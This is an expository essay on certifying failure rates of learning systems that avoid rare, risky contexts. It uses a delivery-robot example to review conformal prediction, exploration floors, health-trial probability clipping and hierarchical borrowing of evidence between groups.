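A guarantee that holds only on average over possible datasets still allows an unlucky dataset to produce an unsafe policy. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a stronger guarantee, that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the tolerance with probability at most δ.

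The system compares many candidate policies on the same data and prefers the boldest one that appears safe, so it can choose a policy that appears safe only by chance. If 20 candidates are all slightly too risky and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing safe, at least one appears safe with probability 64%. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate how far any candidate's estimated risk could fall below its true risk, and add that margin to every estimate. To find the margin, they repeatedly multiply each past round's contribution to the error by random noise and record the largest total across the candidates. If no candidate passes, the system uses a policy already known to be safe.

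The theorem holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so it gives no guarantee at ten or a hundred visits. It also assumes a fixed, finite list of candidates, data-collection rules that converge over time, and action probabilities that stay above some positive minimum.

The smaller that minimum is, the more of the total weight a single round can have. Guo and colleagues bound this share under a further assumption, which they check empirically. With two actions and 100 rounds, including the coming one, the bound is 16% if every action has a probability of at least 5%. If the minimum is 0.1%, the bound is 91%, so the estimate could depend almost entirely on one crossing.

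They replace the sum over all orders with a fast approximation. They fill a table with the probability that each data point came from each round, then adjust it until every row and column adds up to 1. According to Guo and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues' guarantee holds only for exact weights, and the earlier paper does not establish how close its own approximation comes to those weights.

| Task | Risk | Tolerance | Permitted chance of exceeding it | Initial data and new data per round |
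|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers | 4% | 10% | 50, then 20 |
| Stock investment | Picking the worst option | 10% | 10% | 300, then 50 |
| Safety questions for a language model | Wrong answers among those given | 10% | 20% | 512, then 128 |

Guo and colleagues report that their method met the required frequency in all three tasks and had the lowest risk of the methods they compared. They used 500 runs for each of the first two tasks and 200 data histories for the third. On the cancer data, a simpler version that controls only the expected risk stayed below 4% from the start, while the rival methods needed more data to do so.

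But only the first two tasks test feedback. In the third, the researchers fixed the sequence of models in advance, so earlier answers could not affect which model came next. In both papers, the risk estimate combines past rounds from all contexts. To get a guarantee for crossings, the engineers would have to run the method on crossings alone, which would leave them with less data.

### Selective-risk certificates

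Neither guarantee limits the failure rate among the crossings the robot enters. This rate is the selective risk, the average loss over rounds in which the system accepts the task instead of abstaining.

Lamaakal and colleagues describe a controller that certifies the current risk of a system whose data change over time. The controller requests the correct labels for a random sample of recent rounds and computes an upper limit on that risk. If the limit exceeds a threshold, the system abstains and may return to an earlier version or retrain.

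With a threshold of 20%, the controller had no violations on a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, while a version without the certificate had seven. The certificate raised the operating cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units. On images in several artistic styles, it reduced violations from eleven to one. The main results do not include acceptance rates, so they do not show how the certificate behaves as the system abstains more.

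The formula does show this. Selective risk is the share of all rounds that the system accepted and failed, divided by the share it accepted. Lamaakal and colleagues put an upper limit on the first share and a lower limit on the second:

selective risk ≤ (recorded share accepted and failed + margin) / (recorded share accepted − margin).

The margin comes from the confidence sequence and depends on how many rounds were checked, not on how many of them the system accepted. As the system accepts fewer of them, the margin grows relative to both shares.

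Suppose the robot fails at 5% of the crossings it enters, and the engineers check a random sample of the crossings it reached. The table below gives the limits at 95% confidence for a single sample. The last column shows the result of applying the confidence sequence directly to the accepted crossings in the smaller sample.

| Share of crossings accepted | Ratio formula, 1,000 checked | Ratio formula, 10,000 checked | Accepted crossings only, 1,000 checked |
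|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 10% | vacuous | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Part of the weakness therefore comes from the formula. The direct limit also widens as the robot accepts fewer crossings, but much more slowly, and it is still informative at 100.

To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, Lamaakal and colleagues don't let the denominator fall below a minimum acceptance rate. Their theorem then holds only if the true acceptance rate is at least that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10%, but the robot enters only 1% of the crossings it reaches and fails at every one it enters. With enough data, the formula gives a certified failure rate of 0.01/0.10, or 10%, when the true rate is 100%.

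## Requiring a minimum amount of exploration

An exploration floor enforces the minimum acceptance rate that that theorem only assumes, and enforces it separately for each group. It also gives every available context a positive chance of being visited, which reweighting and conformal policy control both require.

### Two kinds of floor

A probability floor requires the system to make an informative visit with at least a fixed probability whenever the group is available. A count floor requires a minimum number of informative visits in each period.

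Suppose the delivery robot reaches 20,000 crossings in 100,000 rounds and its engineers want 738 informative visits, a number explained below. A probability floor of 3.7% gives that many on average, but about half of all runs fall short by chance. With a floor of 3.9%, about 95% of runs get at least 738.

A count floor guarantees a minimum number of visits if enough crossings turn up, but it doesn't control which crossings the robot enters. The robot could meet the floor with quiet crossings, where it fails 10% of the time, and never enter a busy one. A probability floor gives every available crossing a known minimum chance of a visit. The engineers can combine the two by setting a minimum probability, checking the count at the end of each period, and raising the probability if the count is too low.

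Neither floor should count a crossing where the robot waited until the road was empty, unless the engineers want to certify that behaviour.

### Adding a floor to the controller

The engineers choose a floor probability for each group and a minimum gap of 20 rounds between forced visits. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The robot reads the context and finds the groups that contain it. If a fixed safety rule forbids entry, for example because a sensor has failed, the group counts as unavailable and the robot takes the detour.
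2. The planner proposes to enter or to detour, using the current dial.
3. If the planner proposes a detour and the last forced visit was at least 20 rounds ago, the robot enters anyway with a probability equal to the largest floor among the context's groups.
4. The robot records the context, the probability with which it entered and, if it saw one, the outcome.
5. The controller updates the dial with the observed loss, whether or not the visit was forced. After an informative visit, the count of every group containing the context goes up by one.

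The gap keeps the controller's theorem valid. With K = 1, one failure on a forced visit at a low dial value would violate its "eventually safe" condition. But if the robot never fails at low dial values except on forced visits, and makes at most one of those in any 20 rounds, its average loss over 20 rounds is at most 1/20, which equals the target. The condition then holds with K = 20, and the certificate rises only from 0.05021 to

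0.05 + (20 + 20)/100,000 = 0.0504.

The gap also blocks some crossings, so the floor probability must be about 4.3% instead of 3.7% to give 738 visits on average.

### What the visits cost

The figure of 738 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a failure rate to within w in either direction with 95% confidence, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2w²).

This gives 738 visits for w = 0.05 and 185 for w = 0.10, since halving the margin quadruples the number of visits. A normal approximation requires only about 385 visits at the 0.05 margin, even when the failure rate is near one half.

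The next table assumes that each forced visit replaces a round on clear pavement with a 5% failure rate, as in the avoiding run.

| Margin | Visits | Share of rounds | Added average loss if half the visits fail | Failures if half fail | Failures if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 0.19% | 0.0008 | about 92 | about 9 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 0.74% | 0.0033 | about 369 | about 37 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 4.6% | 0.021 | about 2,306 | about 231 |

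The increase of 0.0033 in average loss is small, and the controller would cancel it. Because the dial responds to failures at crossings, the robot would drive more carefully on clear pavement until its failure rate there fell from 5% to about 4.7%. The average loss would return to the target, but about 369 of the 5,000 failures would now be at crossings.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot fails at a crossing, which the average does not measure. If one in a hundred of these failures injured somebody, the 738 visits would result in three or four injuries. Averaging over 100,000 rounds makes the harm look small only because the robot spends most of its time elsewhere.

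Much of this harm is unnecessary. A robot that fails at half its crossings has about a 95% chance of failing at least three of its first ten, which is already strong evidence that its failure rate exceeds the 5% target. The other 728 visits would only refine the estimate of a rate that is plainly too high. Large samples are useful mainly when the failure rate is close to the target, and in that case the robot fails far less often.

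A sensible floor would therefore pause once the evidence against a group is strong, and resume with a small quota after the engineers change the robot's model or its way of crossing. The engineers would need a confidence sequence to judge that evidence, because the results now influence the number of visits. Without the later quota, an unlucky start could still keep the robot away from the group permanently.

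### Updating when labels arrive at random

A floor produces outcomes for a random subset of the contexts that the robot reaches. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the conformal controller to such data for prediction sets. Their method is called Intermittent Quantile Tracking. In each round the system learns the true outcome, or label, with a known probability p. If it does, it moves its threshold q by

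q_new = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α),

where γ is the step size, α is the tolerated miscoverage, and "miss" is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. Without a label, the threshold stays where it is. Dividing by p compensates for the missing labels: if the system sees one label in ten, each one moves the threshold ten times as far.

For a constant step size and scores between 0 and B, their bound on the difference between the miscoverage rate and α over T rounds becomes

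(B/γ + 1/p) / T,

where p is the smallest label probability in the run. Zhao and colleagues state the result for realised miscoverage, but their proof averages over the random arrival of labels. It cannot hold in every single run, because in some runs no label ever arrives and the threshold never moves. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*, give it as a bound on expected coverage, which is the safer reading.

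Suppose the delivery robot predicts the pedestrian's position at all 20,000 crossings it reaches but sees the outcome only when it enters. With γ = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, the bound gives:

| Probability of a label | Expected labels | Bound on the error in expected coverage | Step size after a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.5 |
| 3.7% | 738 | 0.0024 | 1.4 |
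| 0.05% | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |

Ten labels seem to be enough for a useful bound, but the last column shows that the method achieves it through very large updates to the threshold. One observed miss would raise the threshold by 90 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the robot would predict "anywhere" for most or all of the remaining run, as the hedging robot does. Even at 3.7%, a miss at a threshold of 0.5 raises it to about 1.7, and it takes six observed hits, or roughly 160 crossings, to bring it back below 1.

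The engineers can avoid these jumps by making γ proportional to p, so that every label moves the threshold by the same small amount. With a step of 0.05 per label, the bound becomes 21 divided by the expected number of labels, which is 0.028 for 738 labels and 2.1 for ten. These bounds are the same as for a separate threshold updated only on the visits. So with stable prediction sets, the guarantee again depends on the number of informative visits.

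Zhao and colleagues compared both versions on Amazon stock prices, showing the system a random 10% of the true values. At a high learning rate, the version that divides by p produced much wider intervals for about the same coverage. At lower rates, its intervals were narrow and coverage stayed near the 90% target. The drawback of the version with equal steps is that when p varies between rounds, it gives more weight to the contexts with more labels, which for the robot would mean clear pavement.

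In the robot experiments, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations, then hands control back to the human expert when its prediction interval for the expert's next action is too wide. The expert also steps in at random 20% of the time, which sets a minimum probability of expert feedback.

In the first task, a simulated robot had to place a cup where the expert wanted it, and the expert changed the location partway through. The share of time under expert control jumped from about 20% to about 60%. It stayed near 30% for a rival method that asks for help when several copies of its learned policy disagree. Miscoverage peaked at 0.4 and settled at about 0.2, compared with a peak of 1.0 and a final level of 0.4 for the rival. In a second test, a real robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. When the human changed from a straight stroke to a zigzag, the arm asked for more help, and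 after retraining it copied the zigzag more clearly than two of the three rival methods.

These robots requested more supervision in situations they predicted badly, which is the opposite of avoidance. But this depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the threshold for requesting supervision is too high, the system may rely only on the expert's random interventions, and the error can then be large in a short run.

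### Paying for labels with predictions

Skalse and colleagues study a system that must give up its prediction whenever it requests a label, so it never learns whether the prediction sets it issued were right. Their algorithm, OCPQ, requests a label with the same probability ε in every round, whatever the context. It adapts an older forecasting method by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz.

OCPQ chooses among a fixed list of thresholds. A threshold earns a reward if its set contains the label, and a slightly larger one if the set is also small. A miss or a query earns nothing. After a query, the algorithm can work out what every threshold would have earned in that round. It scales up these results to allow for the rounds without labels, then favours the thresholds with the best estimated totals.

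More frequent queries give better estimates but leave fewer rounds for predictions. The cost of querying is ε per round, while the cost of choosing a poor threshold shrinks roughly like 1/√(εT). The two balance when ε is about T^(−1/3), and this is where the query rate comes from. With m thresholds, Skalse and colleagues prove that expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a setting between 0 and 1 and every query counts as a miss. The expected shortfall therefore shrinks at the same rate as the share of queries. For T = 100,000 and 32 thresholds, the query rate is 2.2% and the shortfall is at most 10.2 percentage points. Even β = 1, which removes any reward for small sets, would guarantee only 89.8% coverage.

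The algorithm did better than this bound in experiments. One test used a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 safety categories. Its accuracy dropped from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade it. On the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72%, while the bound guaranteed about 48%. The sets contained three categories on average. With 32 thresholds and labels for about 5% of the prompts, OCPQ needed somewhat larger sets than a method that saw every label.

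A uniform query rate yields almost no labels for a group that the robot avoids. The avoiding run has ten crossings, so a 2.2% rate gives an expected 0.2 labels and an 80% chance of getting none, while clear pavement yields more than 2,000. Even with the visiting run's 8,163 crossings, the same rate would give only about 176 labels.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that varying the query rate with the context and past results cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. That guarantee covers the stream as a whole, so the result is not an argument against querying more often at crossings. If the robot ran a separate copy of OCPQ on the 20,000 crossings it reaches, it would make about 737 queries under the formula, which almost matches the Hoeffding figure by coincidence. Coverage could still fall short by up to 17 percentage points.

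### Probability floors in health trials

Researchers already use probability floors in trials of mobile-health apps such as HeartSteps, which sends people suggestions to be active. A learning algorithm estimates the probability that a suggestion would help at a given moment and uses it to decide at random whether to send one. Without limits, the algorithm could push that probability to 0 or 1, and researchers could no longer compare sending with not sending.

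They prevent this by clipping the probability. The formula in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) is

clipped probability = min(upper limit, max(estimated probability, lower limit)),

with limits chosen by the scientific team. The limits vary between studies:

| Study | Lowest probability of sending | Highest probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2, original design | 0.1 | 0.8 |
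| HeartSteps, according to a later analysis | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Oralytics, design simulations | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| reBandit and MiWaves | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The original HeartSteps limits come from *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which says they let researchers evaluate other policies after the study and keep the algorithm from getting stuck on one policy. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports the slightly different range in the second row.

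Oralytics is an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth well. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) gives the limits used in its simulations. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that clipping gives researchers enough statistical power to answer scientific questions. *reBandit* (2024), which describes an algorithm for reducing cannabis use, and *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) use the same limits as each other.

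These floors are much higher than the robot's 3.7%. The original HeartSteps design has five decision times a day for 90 days, so a participant who was always available would, on average, receive at least 45 suggestions and have at least 90 decision times without one. When researchers reweight the data, no suggestion needs a weight above 10, while the weight can reach 27 at a crossing with a 3.7% chance of entry.

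The floor applies only when the participant is available. According to *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022), HeartSteps never sent a suggestion to someone who was driving. The trial therefore has no data on suggestions to drivers, and running it longer would not produce any.

A minimum amount of exploration also doesn't guarantee enough data for each context. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 72 Oralytics participants with 140 decision times each. The algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts help on a morning after a week of poor brushing and frequent prompts, when the participant had not opened the app the day before. But 500 simulations of the trial, with no benefit from prompts in that situation, showed that the same pattern could easily have arisen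 by chance. In two other situations, the same check supported what the algorithm appeared to have learned.

A 10% or 20% floor on exploration is easy to justify for toothbrushing reminders, because an unwanted reminder is a minor nuisance, but it is harder to justify sending a robot into traffic at random.

### The objection to forced visits

If a cautious system avoids crossings because they are dangerous, forcing it to enter them removes the protection where people need it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) formalizes this objection. In each round, the system either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The possible loss grows with the distance between the current input and the familiar ones, by at most L per unit of distance.

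Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, then in some situations any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward of 1 − L × distance, which makes the expected loss from acting on the first input infinite. They note that the same argument works if the algorithm acts with a constant probability. Lowering a universal floor from 3.7% to 0.1% would not help, because a thousandth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

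The delivery robot's loss never exceeds 1, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But its loss scale assigns the same loss to a near miss and a fatal collision, which is why the exploration floor seemed to add little loss. A floor is defensible only if the worst plausible result of a single visit is tolerable.

Caution can also cause regret. In the second theorem, every input is at distance T from the familiar ones. Acting may always gain 1 or always lose LT − 1, and the system cannot tell which without trying. If it never acts, it may forgo a total of T over T rounds, and if it acts once, it may lose nearly LT. No algorithm can drive its average regret to zero in both cases.

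One algorithm explores only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and acts in each cube until the results show that acting there does harm. The number of visits needed to rule out a harmful cube grows with one over the square of the margin, as in Hoeffding's inequality. Regret per round shrinks to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but very slowly when there are many features. With ten features, total regret over T rounds can grow like T^0.92, before logarithmic factors.

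Under this approach, the robot would have to do a minimum amount of exploration at ordinary crossings, but not at crossings like a six-lane road in fog. It would then collect no data on such roads, so they would have to stay uncertified.

### Substitutes for live exploration

Several alternatives can reduce the harm from exploration, but each measures something slightly different from the robot's own failure rate.

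In a **supervised visit**, the robot enters the crossing while an operator stands ready to stop it. Such visits measure how often the robot and operator fail together and how often the operator intervenes, but not how often the robot would have failed alone. Suppose the operator stops the robot at 300 of 738 crossings and the robot fails at 69 of the other 438. The robot's own failure rate over all 738 crossings is then 9% if every intervention was unnecessary and 50% if every one prevented a failure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the human's input is an action label, which shows how far the robot's choice differs from an expert's, but a different action may still have been safe.

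Supervision also takes staff time. Liaw and Plaut give this as a reason to study systems without a mentor, since having one human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical.

**Recording outcomes while someone else acts.** A human or a backup system handles the crossing while the robot checks its prediction, as it can when it waits at the kerb. Hou and colleagues study a case in which the outcome does not depend on who acts. A small computer near the user quickly produces an approximate answer to a system of linear equations, given as a set of plausible solutions. It then sometimes sends the same problem to a more powerful computer, which returns the exact solution. This solution is the same whatever the first computer answered, so it is a valid test of the set. Larger sets are more likely to be checked, so the most uncertain answers get the most checks.

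At a crossing, this method measures coverage for pedestrians who are near a human operator and may behave differently near a robot. It provides no direct data on the robot's braking, steering or choice of when to go.

In simulation, engineers can run thousands of crossings without risk, including ones too dangerous for a real robot. Trella and colleagues built their simulator by fitting a separate model of brushing behaviour to each of the 72 participants. They used it to test alternatives to the trial's design, such as learning a separate policy for each person, which did slightly worse than a shared policy.

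Simulated visits measure how the robot behaves under the simulator's assumptions. They can expose a planner that fails even in an easy simulated crowd, but they do not count as real crossings. A simulator fitted to the avoiding run's ten crossings would be based on very little data about how crowds behave, and running it for a million rounds would give precise estimates that still contained its errors.

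**Staged entry.** The robot starts with the easiest crossings and moves on to busier ones only after enough good results. The engineers can measure the failure rate at each stage it completes. To draw any conclusion about the next stage, they also need a limit on how quickly the risk can grow, like the rate L in Liaw and Plaut's model. Suppose the robot fails at 10% of crossings with two pedestrians, and each additional pedestrian adds at most five percentage points. Its failure rate is then at most 15% at crossings with three pedestrians, but the upper limit rises to 60% at crossings with twelve.

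Liaw and Plaut fix the radius of the trusted region for a run of given length and leave expanding it after good results to future work. If the risk jumps at some level of crowding, for example because the camera loses track of people who block each other, the assumed limit is wrong, and good results from the earlier stages can't be used to predict the jump.

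## Borrowing evidence from better-visited groups

The robot that avoids crossings has 99,990 rounds of data from clear pavement and ten from crossings. If more crossings would be too dangerous, its engineers can try to learn about crossings from the pavement data. Methods for doing this add no visits to the hard group, so each relies on an assumption about how that group resembles the others.

### Merging groups

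The simplest remedy is to define coarser groups. Suppose the engineers put the ten crowded crossings in one group with 990 quiet driveways, because the robot meets cars at both. If the merged group has its own threshold, its realised coverage is within 21/n of 90%, which is 2.1 percentage points for n = 1,000. For the ten crossings alone, the bound would be vacuous because 21/10 is greater than 1.

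But the ten crossings can change the coverage over all 1,000 rounds by only one percentage point. If the robot's prediction sets contained the outcome at 900 of the 990 driveways and at none of the crossings, the merged group's coverage would be 90%. The merged figure is informative about crossings only if the robot's errors there resemble its errors at driveways.

In *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, Zecchin and Simeone (2024) calibrated a model that outlines tumours, using a single threshold for images from several sources. The share of tumour area that the model missed met its long-run target, but results on one source were poor.

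Merging hard groups with each other is more useful. If ten avoided groups have ten visits each and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 26% for each group to 3% for all ten together, assuming independent draws. This limit still applies only to the average failure rate across the groups. The average would be 3% if one of ten equally weighted groups failed 30% of the time and the others never failed.

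### Adding up group effects

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) keeps the groups separate but fits a number for each of them jointly on a fixed calibration sample. As in the online methods, the threshold for a context adds the numbers of all the groups that contain it. The BatchGCP algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise the average pinball loss.

Groups can share data this way only where they overlap. Suppose the 90th percentile of the scores is 0.2 on pavement by day, 0.3 on pavement after dark and 0.6 at crossings by day, and the robot has never entered a crossing after dark. The fit starts from 0.2 and adds 0.1 for darkness and 0.4 for a crossing, which gives a threshold of 0.7 for crossings after dark. Without visits to those crossings, this threshold relies on the assumption that the two effects add up. If headlights make pedestrians at dark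 crossings especially hard to track, 0.7 is too low.

Crossings and clear pavement do not overlap, so the method borrows nothing between them. Its guarantee also weakens for rare groups. For T independent calibration rounds, Jung and colleagues' bound on a group's coverage error shrinks, apart from logarithms, like

1 / (T × share²)^(1/4),

where the share is the probability that a round falls in the group. If a group becomes half as common, T must quadruple to keep the same bound. In the running example, even the most favourable constants make the bound vacuous for a group with 8.2% of 100,000 rounds. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take about 18 billion rounds.

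The method did much better than this in experiments, but the groups tested were common. In a synthetic test with 15,000 calibration points, each of the 20 overlapping groups contained about half the data, and coverage was almost exactly on target in all of them. For a test on census data, Jung and colleagues left out the four racial categories with the fewest people.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, include the coming round in the fit. For each possible outcome, they add its score to the calibration scores, refit the thresholds and keep the outcome if its score is no higher than the new threshold. If the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, average coverage in every named group is then at least 1 − α. With continuous scores, it is also at most

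1 − α + (number of groups) / ((T + 1) × share).

The denominator is roughly the expected number of visits. For two groups, the visiting robot's sets can exceed 90% coverage at crossings by at most 0.02 percentage points. With ten expected visits, the limit rises to 20 points, so the formula allows 100% coverage, which a set containing every outcome would provide. When groups do not overlap, the method reduces to Mondrian prediction, so it needs the same nine visits to produce a finite set.

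The guarantee also holds simultaneously for every new mix of the named groups, so the delivery company would not need to know in advance how common crossings are in another city. But the theorem requires the groups that matter in the new mix to have a positive probability of appearing in the old data, so it does not cover a group that the robot never enters.

### Learning all groups at once

Multi-group learning tries to build one model that works well for every named group. Jung and colleagues' second algorithm, BatchMVP, does this for multivalid coverage. It finds the combination of group and threshold with the largest value of

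(share of rounds) × (coverage error)²,

then shifts the threshold for those rounds and repeats the search until every group's total is small enough.

Suppose the avoiding robot's prediction sets miss at every crossing. The error is 0.9 and the share is 0.0001, so the squared error times the share is 0.000081. An error of one percentage point on clear pavement gives 0.0001. The algorithm would therefore correct the small error on pavement before the complete failure at crossings. If its tolerance were 0.0001, it would never correct the crossings.

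Jung and colleagues deliberately allow larger errors in rarer groups, because a finite sample cannot support the same accuracy for every group. A multi-group guarantee therefore formally applies to every group, but in the smallest groups the allowed error may be so large that any level of coverage satisfies it.

### Sharing between similar contexts

Zecchin and Simeone's method, L-ARC, shares data between similar contexts without using named groups. Its threshold has a constant part and a local part. After a miss, the constant part rises equally for all contexts, while the local part rises most at the current context. A kernel function sets how quickly the local increase fades with distance from that context. The assumption is that contexts close together under the kernel have similar errors.

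Closeness depends on the features the engineers choose. If these include the width of the road but not the number of pedestrians, the method treats a busy crossing like a quiet one. If they do include the number of pedestrians, the contexts closest to a busy crossing are other busy crossings, which the robot also avoids.

Zecchin and Simeone bound how far the long-run average loss in a region of contexts can exceed its target when draws are independent and come from one distribution. The bound is looser for rarer regions. If a region's contexts are nearly identical under the kernel and unlike all others, the bound is about one divided by the region's share of the draws at a kernel height of 1, which they used in their experiments. For losses between 0 and 1, this is vacuous whatever the share, and more rounds do not improve it. Their separate bound for arbitrary sequences is also vacuous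 at that kernel height.

In the experiments, long-run error rates still approached their targets. L-ARC also reduced the differences between tumour-image sources and, in electricity demand forecasts, between weekdays and weekends. Weekends make up two days in seven, so the electricity test provides little evidence about very rare contexts.

### Groups as draws from a population

Hierarchical methods treat the groups as a sample from a population. For example, a researcher with data from many schools can use the differences between them to judge how much a new school may differ from them.

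For the delivery robot, the engineers could divide the easy ground into 20 types, such as park paths and driveways, with about 5,000 visits each. Crowded crossings would be the 21st group. The method assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes crossings from the other 20.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) introduced hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP) for the first observation from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes HCP as splitting the existing groups, called reference groups, into one set for training a predictor and another for calibrating it. With 20 reference groups split evenly, each of the ten calibration groups has weight 1/11, divided equally among its scores. The remaining 1/11 goes to an infinite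 score, which stands in for the new group.

For a 95% target, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these weighted scores. Since the infinite score carries about 9% of the weight, that percentile is infinite. A finite threshold requires

1 / (number of calibration groups + 1) ≤ α,

which means at least 19 calibration groups for a 95% target. This is the same minimum as for a single group, with groups in place of visits. More visits to the ten existing groups would not help, and HCP cannot use the ten crossings that the robot has already entered.

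Mallick and colleagues' method, GHCP, can use them. It works as follows:

1. It selects reference groups that have more visits than the test group. In the experiments, it kept up to half of the reference groups, choosing those closest in size to the test group, and trained a general predictor on the others.
2. It picks one of the selected groups at random as a donor, assigns the donor's visit count to the test group and drops the donor from the calibration data. The test group now counts as a group of ordinary size with some visits still to come.
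3. It uses half of the test group's visits to move the predictions towards that group's own average outcome. In each calibration group, it does the same with an equal number of visits.
4. It gives the test group and the remaining calibration groups equal weight. Within the test group, only the weight of the visits still to come goes to an infinite score.

Suppose GHCP selects ten groups with 21 visits each, and the test group has 15. It uses seven of the 15 to adjust the predictions, which leaves eight observed scores and six still to come. The infinite score has weight 1/10 × 6/14 = 0.043, which is below 0.05, so a 95% target gives a finite set. If the test group has only ten visits, GHCP uses five to adjust the predictions. The weight is then 1/10 × 11/16 = 0.069, and the set is infinite.

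In this setting, GHCP needs 14 visits for a finite set at a 95% target, only five fewer than a threshold based on the test group alone, which needs 19. The difference grows with more groups. If GHCP selects 14 groups of this size, ten visits are enough, and if it selects 20, it needs none.

Mallick and colleagues tested GHCP in simulations and on the incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California. Each trial had 20 reference groups. In the simulations, a group's typical outcome was a value between 1 and 25 plus a random shift with a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the average width of the prediction intervals, with coverage in brackets.

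| Visits to the test group | Simulation, 95% target | Simulation, 90% target | Incomes, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite (100%) | 34.2 (92%) | $523,000 (98%) |
| 5 | infinite (100%) | 27.5 (93%) | $316,000 (97%) |
| 10 | infinite (100%) | 21.2 (92%) | $248,000 (96%) |
| 15 | 21.3 (98%) | 17.5 (91%) | $201,000 (95%) |
| 20 | 15.8 (95%) | 13.6 (89%) | $175,000 (94%) |
| HCP, which ignores these visits | infinite (100%) | 33.5 (93%) | $531,000 (98%) |

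Much of the improvement comes from the test group's own data. Without the adjustment in the third step, the simulated intervals for a 90% target would still be 26.7 wide after 20 visits. With no visits, GHCP does about as well as HCP.

The theorem guarantees coverage on average over the groups that could have been the test group. A 90% guarantee can therefore hold even if coverage is 100% in nine groups out of ten and zero in the tenth.

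### When the test group is an avoided one

The robot avoids crossings because it fails there more often than elsewhere, so the engineers have little data on crossings and need to borrow more. Crossings are therefore not a random draw from the kinds of ground the robot drives on, which is evidence against exchangeability even before anyone looks at a prediction score.

GHCP also assumes that a reference group's visit count carries no information about its outcomes. The avoiding run violates this assumption because bad outcomes cause low visit counts. Mallick and colleagues say that their guarantee no longer applies when the assumption fails. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.75 between a group's size and the random shift in its outcomes, the lowest coverage was 89.1% against a target of 90%, a shortfall within the simulation's margin of error.

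But they drew the test group at random, so it was as typical as any other. In the income data, they dropped the 53 areas with fewer than 21 records, then withheld some of the remaining areas' records. The test areas had few observations because of the experiment's design, not because of their incomes. These results support GHCP for a group that is new or only partly surveyed, but not for one that a system has learned to avoid.

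Because of how GHCP weights groups, it can do very badly on an unusual one. It can return a finite set without any visits only if it selects at least 1/α groups. The test group then has at most a share α of the weight, so its own scores cannot raise the threshold above the highest reference score. Suppose GHCP selects all 20 kinds of easy ground for a 90% target, and every crossing score is higher than every score elsewhere, even after the adjustment. The sets then miss at every crossing, no matter how many more visits are made.

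With ten selected groups of 21 visits each and a 95% target, the test group's own scores affect the threshold. But if they are all higher than the reference scores, average coverage is only 78% after 15 visits and 55% after 20. Coverage falls because the weight on the infinite score shrinks, which moves the threshold to a lower score within the test group.

### Testing for similarity

The engineers can test a borrowed threshold by fixing it in advance, entering some crossings and counting the misses. The visits must be separate from those used to set the threshold. For a 90% target, they might reject the threshold after at least four misses in ten visits, or at least 13 in 78. If the visits are independent, the chances of rejection are:

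| True coverage at crossings | Rejected after 10 visits | Rejected after 78 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 12% | 81% |
| 50% | 83% | over 99% |

Ten visits are usually enough to detect a threshold that covers only half the outcomes, but not a shortfall of ten percentage points, so passing the test is weak evidence of similarity. To show with 95% confidence that the borrowed sets cover at least 90% of outcomes, the robot needs at least 29 crossings without a miss. With 29 crossings, the engineers could calibrate a separate threshold with the same confidence instead of borrowing.

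Without any new visits, the engineers can treat each reference group in turn as the test group and see whether data from the others cover its outcomes. They can also check whether groups with fewer visits have higher scores. With 20 groups, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the second check can miss a moderate relationship. Both checks can reveal differences among the reference groups, but neither includes the avoided group.

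A robot can record how pedestrians move at crossings by watching from the kerb, although they are not reacting to a robot in the road. If it records them at randomly chosen times, the engineers can compare its prediction errors at crossings with those on easier ground. Data from the ten crossings the robot entered could be misleading, because those were probably the quietest.

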